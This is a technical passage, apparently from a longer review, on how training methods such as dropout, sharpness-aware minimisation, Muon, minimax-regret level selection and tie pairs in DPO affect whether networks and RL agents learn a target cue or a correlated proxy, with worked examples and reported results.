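Dropping hidden neurons penalises the squared contribution of each neuron, not of each cue. If ten neurons each contribute a tenth of the output, their squares add up to 0.1, compared with 1 for a single neuron that produces the whole output. But when two cues, A and B, always agree, a neuron that responds to A can have the same activity on every training example as one that responds to B. Ten neurons for A then incur the same penalty as five for A and five for B, so the penalty doesn't push the network to use both cues.

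Theoretical results for linear networks agree. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) shows that dropout tends to equalise the sizes of the hidden neurons' weights in a network with one hidden layer. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) relates dropout to a penalty on the square of the summed strengths of the patterns in the network's map from input to output. Like the absolute-value penalty, this penalty favours a few patterns over many.

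Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, estimated how much of the information in each layer of a network was redundant, meaning available from several neurons separately. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons on two small tasks: copying the first of two inputs, and reporting whether the two inputs differed. They used dropout rates of 0%, 10%, 30% and 50%.

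Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. Copying networks trained with dropout could lose more than half of their neurons before performance suffered, but networks on the other task were still fragile when the researchers removed the neurons that mattered most in combination. In the copying task, dropout also reduced the information the networks kept about the second input. That input was irrelevant to the answer, so the experiment doesn't test what dropout does to a second cue that predicts the answer perfectly.

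Dropout can also reduce the number of things a network represents. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues trained small networks on three parity tasks at dropout rates from 0% to 90%. They broke the activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active features at a time. With p_i as feature i's share of all the activation, the effective number of features is

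F = e^H, where H = −(sum of p_i × ln p_i).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2.

The number of effective features fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50%, and fell most sharply in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that copies of features leave less capacity for other features. They call the finding exploratory. Accuracy also fell, so the network may have failed to learn some features it needed.

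These results help explain why dropout didn't restore the curved boundary between the two crescents. They are also consistent with the backups described earlier, which were mostly copies of one route, although such backups also appear without dropout.

### Penalising large logits

Spectral decoupling, which did restore the curved boundary, replaces weight decay with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared logit of each example. Cross-entropy alone always rewards a larger margin. With the penalty, the push on an example's margin m is q − λm, where q is still the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. The push stops when

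q = λm.

If λ is 0.01, this happens at a margin of about 3.4, and the figure is the same for every example.

Under weight decay, each example's final margin in a linearised network is a weighted sum of all the examples' q's. The weights depend on the strengths of the features, so a strong feature can reduce the response to a weak one. The logit penalty cancels out these strengths, so each example reaches its own margin independently if the network is flexible enough. In the crescents, horizontal position alone gives large margins to points far from the boundary and small margins to points near it. Making the network more confident overshoots on the far points, so the network has to use vertical position to even out the margins.

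The argument does not apply when one cue can produce the same margin on every example. In the two-path model, the penalty speeds or slows both paths by the same factor. With starting weights of 0.01, A still supplies 99.6% of the margin when training stops at 3.4. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, likewise notes that spectral decoupling needs data in which no single simple feature predicts perfectly.

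Pezeshki and colleagues used such data in their main test in *Gradient Starvation*. The networks classified handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data.

| Training | Test accuracy |
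|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 68.4% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on grey digits | 73.0% |

The penalised network had still learned colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, both networks scored 9.4%, but the penalised one was much less confident. With the digits back, the penalised network used both cues, but shape outweighed colour.

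A suitable penalty can shift a network towards the target, but someone has to find the right settings. Pezeshki and colleagues chose theirs using the test data, in which colour was usually misleading, and they warn that developers can't normally do this. In their hair-colour experiment, a version of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. They set that version's four adjustable numbers to give the best worst-group accuracy.

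### Taking the gradient from a worse position

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Its inventors designed it to find flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) found that SAM also helps networks learn a second cue.

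Suppose the layers below the output give an easy cue a value of 4 and a hard cue a value of 1, and both output weights are 1. The margin is then 5 and q is 0.7%. Cutting the easy cue's weight four times as much as the hard cue's raises the loss fastest. A move of length 0.5 in that direction reduces the weights to 0.51 and 0.88, which lowers the margin to 2.9 and raises q to 5%.

This helps the hard cue in two ways. The example now provides about 7.5 times as much error to learn from. The output weight also multiplies the gradient that reaches the layers below, so if both cues are equally sensitive to the weights, the hard cue now learns 1.7 times as fast as the easy one instead of equally fast.

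Springer and colleagues separated these effects on artificial data with an easy linear cue and a hard spiral cue, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Ordinary training learned the spiral badly, while a simplified SAM that moved only the output weights learned both cues. Each effect alone improved learning of the spiral, and the two together matched SAM.

They then trained decoders on four datasets that each had two labelled cues. The table gives the decoders' error for the harder cue, with the standard deviation over four runs.

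| Data | Harder cue | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | Gender | 20.9 ± 0.9% | 15.1 ± 1.1% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.8 ± 1.0% | 19.7 ± 2.0% |
| Digit paired with car or truck | Vehicle | 12.7 ± 1.1% | 10.2 ± 0.5% |
| Digit paired with clothing | Clothing | 11.6 ± 1.9% | 10.5 ± 0.4% |

The first and third improvements are clear, but the other two are small compared with the variation between runs. All four are decoder scores, which don't show which cues the network's output depends on. SAM improves weakly learned cues whether or not they are wanted. In Waterbirds, for example, the harder cue was the background, which is usually the proxy.

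The effect may also be temporary. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) analysed SAM in the two-path model, with cues of strengths 1 and 2. If training drives the loss to zero, standard SAM ends up relying on the stronger cue alone, as ordinary gradient descent does. Before that, it can rely mainly on the weaker cue and gradually shift to the stronger one, so the cue it uses can depend on when training stops. Larger starting weights also favour the stronger cue.

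A variant of SAM that moves every weight by the same amount ρ can even make the choice of the weaker cue permanent. If both weights in a two-layer path start below ρ, the path's contribution shrinks to zero. If only B's path starts above ρ, the network ends up using B alone, so SAM has only changed which single cue the network uses.

### Muon and the size of the batch

The optimiser Muon breaks the gradient of each weight matrix down into patterns, as in the decomposition behind gradient starvation, and gives them all the same strength. A weak pattern then changes the weights as fast as a strong one.

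*To Use or not to Use Muon* compares a simplified Muon with ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent learns the patterns one at a time and takes time proportional to 1/s to start learning a pattern of strength s. The simplified Muon learns all the patterns at once and finishes each in time proportional to √s, so it finishes the weakest first.

In its experiment on digits with a telltale pixel, the study also tested images that carried the pixel belonging to a different digit. At the end of training, the network trained by stochastic gradient descent followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the network trained with Muon on the same data followed the pixel more often. Muon's equal treatment of the cues helped the pixel because the pixel was the weaker cue here.

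Learning everything at once can also keep a network from finding a rule that its inputs share. In a second task, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output all used the same simple rule, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. Gradient descent learned the common rule and got the other pairings right. The simplified Muon learned the training pairings equally well, but memorised them separately and failed on the rest.

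Muon also can't separate cues that always vary together in the training data. If a first layer receives two such cues, its gradient contains a single pattern that blends them, and Muon changes the strength of that pattern but not the proportion of each cue in it.

How far Muon removes simplicity bias depends on the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) explain why in *From Parallel to Sequential*, using a one-dimensional version of Muon that keeps only the sign of each gradient. Without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both become 1. If a small batch adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign is often wrong, and it averages 0.08 for the first gradient and 0.16 for the second. The average step is then roughly proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent, so the network learns strong features faster.

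In the experiments on reconstructing matrices, small batches restored learning in order of strength. In image and language models, smaller batches also gave simpler representations, with fewer independent patterns accounting for most of the activity. But the digit-and-pixel experiments used batches too, and Muon still behaved differently from stochastic gradient descent. So knowing that a network was trained with Muon isn't enough to predict how evenly it will learn its cues, and changing the batch size may change which cue it uses.

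### Forbidding what earlier networks learned

Yunis tried a more direct approach on the pictures that pair a 0 or 1 with a car or truck. The method, a form of projected gradient descent, trains a network in rounds. After each round, it finds the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix. It then restarts the network from fresh weights and removes those directions from the weights and from every gradient step, so the new network has to find another solution.

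In the first rounds, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong, and swapping the vehicles made no difference. After many rounds, swapping the vehicles made more than 70% of answers wrong, and the digits mattered much less. A version of the method that treated each matrix as one long list of numbers did not produce this shift, probably because such lists can be at right angles to each other without differing in any important way. Muon did not produce it on the same pictures either.

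The later networks made more errors on ordinary test pictures because the method had destroyed much of the information they could get from the digits. The method had mostly replaced one cue with another. Together, the networks use both cues, but an individual network may not use them evenly.

The method gave almost no benefit on larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ten image classifiers on small ImageNet pictures, then trained a linear classifier on their combined activations to recognise the 100 classes of another dataset.

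| Networks | Accuracy on the new classes |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten networks with different seeds | 29.8% |
| Ten networks from projected gradient descent | 30.4% |
| Ten networks with a penalty on similarity | 35.7% |

Forbidding directions in the weights apparently still let the networks relearn the same features in a different arrangement. The penalty in the last row compares activations instead. It measures, from 0 to 1, how closely two networks match in which examples they give similar activations, and adds that number to the loss. The gain of six points is good evidence that separate training runs leave useful features unlearned, though it doesn't show which cues the original networks used.

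The same penalty did not help language models. Yunis trained groups of six small transformers on children's stories and measured their cross-entropy (lower is better) on Simple English Wikipedia.

| Method | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| Similarity penalty, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Reward for disagreeing with the group, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
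| Extra weight on an earlier network's errors, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| Extra weight where an earlier network was unsure, two versions | 7.65 |

None of the differences is large enough to matter. The similarity penalty seems to have failed because the models reduced it without learning to predict differently. Measurements inside the models showed that their activations had become less alike, but the gradients of their prediction loss were as similar as before. Yunis suspects the other methods failed because they can't distinguish a different but correct prediction from a different and wrong one. The experiments used small models and one pair of datasets, but the search was fairly thorough.

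### Two cues in use, and still no reason to prefer the target

If one of these methods trains a network to use the target as well as the proxy, rather than the proxy alone, the network will probably perform better when the proxy is missing. In the first table, removing A leaves an output of 0.33 under input dropout and 0 under the absolute-value penalty.

Input dropout gives both cues equal shares, so the output is zero when they conflict. This replaces a confident wrong answer with a tie if A was the proxy, but it also replaces a right answer with a tie if A was the target. When target and proxy agree in every training example, swapping the names "target" and "proxy" changes neither the data nor the loss, so the method can only respond to properties such as strength and size.

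Spreading use over several cues can even make a network use a proxy it would otherwise ignore. Suppose the target always predicts the answer, the proxy does so 90% of the time, and both have the same strength. Least squares gives the target a weight of 1 and the proxy a weight of 0. With input dropout at p = ½, the weights become 0.40 and 0.24. When the two cues conflict, the network still follows the target, but its output is only 0.17, compared with 1 without dropout.

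A developer who wants a network to keep working when a cue is missing may accept that drawback. But if the network should follow the target cue when cues conflict, the training process has to include information about which cue is the target. Pezeshki and colleagues in effect provided this information when they chose their settings using pictures whose colours usually indicated the wrong label.

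## Training data that separate the target from the proxy

A designer can encourage training to favour the target by adding situations in which following the proxy gives a worse result than following the target. The number of situations needed depends on how much worse the result is in each one.

### How rare is too rare

Suppose a share e of the training situations separates the two goals, and an agent that follows the proxy loses R of its return (the total reward for an episode) in each of them. It loses nothing in the rest, so on average the proxy costs it

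e × R.

Training stops short of the exact optimum. If it reliably gets only to within d of the best possible average return, it can produce an agent that follows the proxy everywhere, unless the share e exceeds d/R. The table gives this threshold for returns between 0 and 1.

| Loss R in each separating situation | Threshold if d = 0.05 | Threshold if d = 0.01 | Threshold if d = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
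| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |

An agent above the threshold may still follow the proxy some of the time. If it does so in a fraction f of the separating situations, it loses f × e × R. With e at 10%, R at 1 and d at 0.01, training could leave f as high as 10%. An agent below the threshold need not follow the proxy, because the calculation gives only how much proxy-following training could leave uncorrected. The simplicity and availability of the cues also affect what the agent learns.

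Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if levels separating the target from the proxy make up at most a fraction d of the training levels, some policy comes within d of the best training return while pursuing the proxy wherever the two goals differ.

### Moved coins and moved cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. Placing it at random in 2% of levels made a large difference, and larger shares helped further. At 2%, an agent that missed every moved coin would have lost, on average, at most 0.2 of the 10 points available per level, so a loss of 2% or less was enough to affect training. The researchers counted agents that died or got stuck separately, to avoid mistaking those failures for ignoring the coin.

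They placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right of their maze and enlarged the region in stages. Agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was rarely in the exact corner by then. The formula suggests that the proxy persisted because R was tiny, even though the share e was close to 1. An agent that heads for the corner and takes the cheese when it gets near loses only a few steps. Agents may therefore learn more from a few levels in which the proxy fails badly than from many in which it nearly works.

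### Training where the agent does worst

Moving the coin requires someone to have noticed that its position matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead looked for separating levels automatically, using regret. An agent's regret in a level is

best possible return − the agent's return.

In minimax-regret training, a procedure called the adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so such levels become common in training even if they were rare at first. Choosing levels by low return alone would work less well, because the adversary could fill the training with unsolvable mazes. Those mazes have zero regret, since every agent gets nothing in them.

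They prove that if training comes within d of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent's return is within d of the best possible under any mix of the available levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, and the trained agent loses at most d in each level. This bound does not depend on the share e. Ordinary training can leave the proxy in place if eR is at most d, whereas minimax-regret training can do so only if R itself is at most d, however small e is.

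They tested the idea in three small worlds:

- In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze.
- In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and going to the dish is the proxy.
- In the third, the mouse collects keys and earns reward by opening chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for themselves wastes time.

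Between 0.001% and 10% of the generated levels were separating levels. Ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world, before agents reliably pursued the true goal. Training for much longer, which should lower d, helped only slightly in the dish world. The generator kept making new levels, so the agents couldn't memorise the rare ones the way Puli and colleagues' classifier had memorised its conflict cases.

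One of the two adversaries tested stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other also makes random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that cause high regret. In the corner world, every version of regret-based training worked when 1% of generated levels separated the goals. The editing adversary with exact regret values worked well in all three worlds at every nonzero share of such levels.

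Calculating regret exactly required a program that solved each maze, which designers of harder tasks rarely have. They can instead estimate regret by subtracting the agent's recent return from the best return it has ever achieved in that level. Suppose a level offers a maximum return of 10, but the agent has never got more than 2. If it still gets 2, the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 8. Something similar happened in the key world, where chests were scarce in the test levels and agents seldom reached a high return by chance. There, the editing adversary with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

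The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the levels the adversary picks. Designers mostly check rewards in ordinary situations, so they could easily miss an error in a rare situation until the adversary filled the training with such situations.

### Why more preference data doesn't remove the proxy

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026), Moya, Semendinger and colleagues study when preference training on pairs of answers leaves a model relying on spurious features, such as length, that correlate with the preferred answer in training but don't make it better.

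They analyse a model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. For each pair, let c be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and s the winner's length minus the loser's. With both differences scaled so that their average square is 1, training settles where

weight on length = (2/β) × (average s − r × average c) / (1 − r²).

Here r is the average of c × s, and β is the DPO setting that Jia and Wu varied. The formula is an approximation that applies when training changes the model's scores only a little.

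Suppose winners are better in 65% of pairs and longer in 60%, and quality and length favour the same answer in 70%. If each difference is either +1 or −1, the averages of c and s are 0.3 and 0.2, and r is 0.4. With β at 1, the weights are 0.52 on quality and 0.19 on length. More pairs of the same kind would give more precise estimates of these averages but wouldn't change the averages themselves, so no amount of such data would remove the weight on length.

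Under the theorem, the weight is "generically" not zero, but there are important exceptions. In the example, if length's link with quality were the only influence, the average of s would be 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12, and the formula would give length no weight. The actual average is 0.2, so winners are longer more often than quality explains. Perhaps the judges liked long answers, or perhaps length reveals something about quality that the model's other features miss. If people judged by quality alone and the model could measure it perfectly, unlimited data could remove the weight on the proxy.

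### Equally good pairs with balanced labels

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. They pick the winner of each pair by coin flip and leave the training method unchanged.

Random labels can remove a model's preference for longer answers. Suppose the model gives the longer answer a lead of 2 in the logit purely for its length. When the coin flip favours the longer answer, the model gives the other answer a probability of only 12%, so q is 12% and the push towards length is weak. When the flip favours the shorter answer, q is 88% and the push away from length is strong. On average, the weight on length falls until the lead is zero and the pushes balance. The weight on quality gets no push either way, because the two answers are equally good.

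Labelling the ties in one direction would introduce a new bias. Training on ties alone would remove the proxy but would not teach the model to rank better answers higher, so the training data must also include ordinary pairs.

The next table adds ties to the worked example. The assumed average squared length difference is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, the ratio the researchers used in their linear experiments.

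| Share of ties | Weight on length | Weight on quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.59 |

The weight on quality rises towards 0.60, the value it would have if length were unavailable. In the researchers' linear models, ties also reduced the weights on spurious features by about the predicted amount and moved the quality weights towards the values they would have had without those features.

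Besides equally good pairs, the proof requires that features divide into causal and spurious ones, that the score is a weighted sum of them, and that training changes scores only slightly. It also assumes that adding ties doesn't strengthen the remaining pull towards spurious features, though it can when several of those features interact. Exact equality matters less, since near-ties worked in the experiments as long as the answers differed much more in spurious features than in quality.

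### A small network and a language model

Neither of the next two experiments met all these assumptions. In the first, a random network scrambled the features before a small network learned to score them. The causal features were noisy measurements of a hidden quality, while a shortcut feature tracked that quality far more precisely, so even an ideal predictor would have relied on the shortcut.

When the researchers reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality, the network chose the better item in only about 25% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure hardly changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up 25% of a large training set, accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to about 70%, and accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed the same. The network still relied on the spurious features, but less than before, as its accuracy was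 about 45 percentage points higher when they agreed with quality than when they didn't, down from 70.

The second experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities decided which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees matched the ranking these produced almost perfectly. Ties made up 30% of the data in the last two rows.

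| Training | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differed little in the irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differed greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The tie-trained models saw more pairs in total, but the last two rows used the same number of ties, so the size of the contrast mattered. The best model did better with the correlation reversed than with no correlation, possibly because it still gave the irrelevant details a small weight. Under a reversed correlation, these details shrink the better hotel's lead but may be too weak to overturn it, whereas uncorrelated details add noise that can flip close comparisons.

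With only 10% ties, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11 points, about half the gain from 50%. These results come from one small model and artificial data, and ties may hurt performance elsewhere. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse at translation and summarisation. Versions of DPO that treat a tie as a possible outcome avoided this decline.

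### Choosing which ties to use

In a follow-up from October 2026, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues study which ties help most. They first train a model on ordinary pairs, then score a pool of candidate ties and train a new model with the best ones included.

If the model already gives two answers equal scores, the tie has nothing to correct. One rule therefore picks the ties in which the model most strongly prefers one answer. For a preference of size m, measured as a logit, the expected benefit is proportional to

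m × tanh(m/2).

A tie with a preference of 2 is worth about 12 times as much as one with a preference of 0.5. This rule needs only the model's scores, and it is the best rule that uses only scores if the spurious differences follow a bell curve of the right shape. Another rule takes more computation. It uses the gradients to estimate each tie's influence, including how the other weights would readjust. In linear models, it correctly predicted the sign of the influence for 99.8% of ties, some of which would have increased reliance on the proxy.

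| Task, with 500 ties | Random choice | Strongest preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Safe answers, with emojis as the proxy | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Both columns give accuracy under reversed correlations. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as the selection approaches the whole pool, so selection reduces training time more than it raises the best achievable accuracy. *Selective Tie Learning* also starts from a pool that the researchers built by swapping the irrelevant hotel details or deleting the emojis, which required knowing the proxy in advance.

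### What the designer has to know

| Method | What the designer has to know | What the designer can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the coin | The proxy, and the right behaviour when it conflicts with the target | A search for difficult levels |
| Minimax regret | How to generate varied situations, the right reward in each, and roughly the best return possible | The proxy's name |
| Tie training | Which outcomes are equally good | The proxy's name, if the ties happen to differ in it |

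If the designer can name the proxy and build cases where it conflicts with the target, training on those cases is usually the most direct remedy. But once they outnumber the ordinary cases, the proxy is wrong more often than right, and a network can learn to do the opposite of what the proxy predicts. Ties, where the proxy favors neither answer, avoid this problem because they stop changing the proxy's weight once it reaches zero.

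Ties suit proxies that nobody has thought of, since a varied collection of equally good answers will differ in many features by chance. They need a judge who can recognise equal quality, however. Minimax regret needs neither a named proxy nor such a judge, but it does need a simulator and a reward that holds up in unusual situations. (Naming the intended feature in the prompt, which often helped in the contests between text features, requires knowing only the target.)

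### When no training situation separates the goals

All these methods, including those that use ties, need objects from the empty cells of the colour-and-shape grid. A red circle and a blue circle have the same shape and different colours, but the blue circle is itself a conflict case. If colour and shape coincide in all the available data, any two objects that are equal in one are equal in the other, so a network can't learn from a tie between them which to follow.

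Sometimes training data lack examples that separate the target from the proxy only because nobody has created them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents using a generator that produced no separating levels. Replaying stored levels couldn't help, and neither could edits that kept the cheese in the corner. But when edits could create separating levels, the editing adversary could still prevent agents from learning the proxy.

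In other cases people can create a situation where the target and the proxy conflict but can't say which answer is right. A comment under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a judge who can tell only whether an answer looks good on careful inspection. Ties chosen by that judge can reduce a model's reliance on looking good at a glance, but not its reliance on looking good on careful inspection, because the tied answers are equal in that respect. The same limit applies to any judge whose approval differs from real quality, since the judge will favor the answer they approve of wherever the two conflict.

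If the training data include no correctly labeled situation that separates the target from the proxy, the designer has to rely on the training method's biases or arrange for the agent to ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar.

### Testing where training could not reach

Testing a network requires less knowledge than training it, because a tester can record the network's behavior without knowing which behavior is correct. The choice between a yellow gem and a red line was such a test.

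Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual trained agents in more detail by placing the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, with the same walls and starting point each time. Some agents reached the cheese only when it was in certain parts of the maze. These parts covered more of the maze when training included a larger share of levels that separate the target from the proxy, and when the adversaries were better. A map of results by cheese position describes such an agent better than an average does.

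If an agent succeeded in all 122 randomly chosen positions, its failure rate for positions chosen the same way could still be as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence. This figure doesn't apply to situations that the test left out, such as larger mazes or new objects.

A finite set of tests also cannot single out one goal. The permeable wall in CoinRun ruled out one rival to "move right", but others remain possible. If ten kinds of conflict remain untested and each could go either way, 1,024 rules fit everything observed. Tests of the network's internals can make some of these rules much less plausible, for example by showing that the answer depends on a route that carries only shape. But both behavioural and internal tests will miss another route if it becomes active only under conditions that no test has included.
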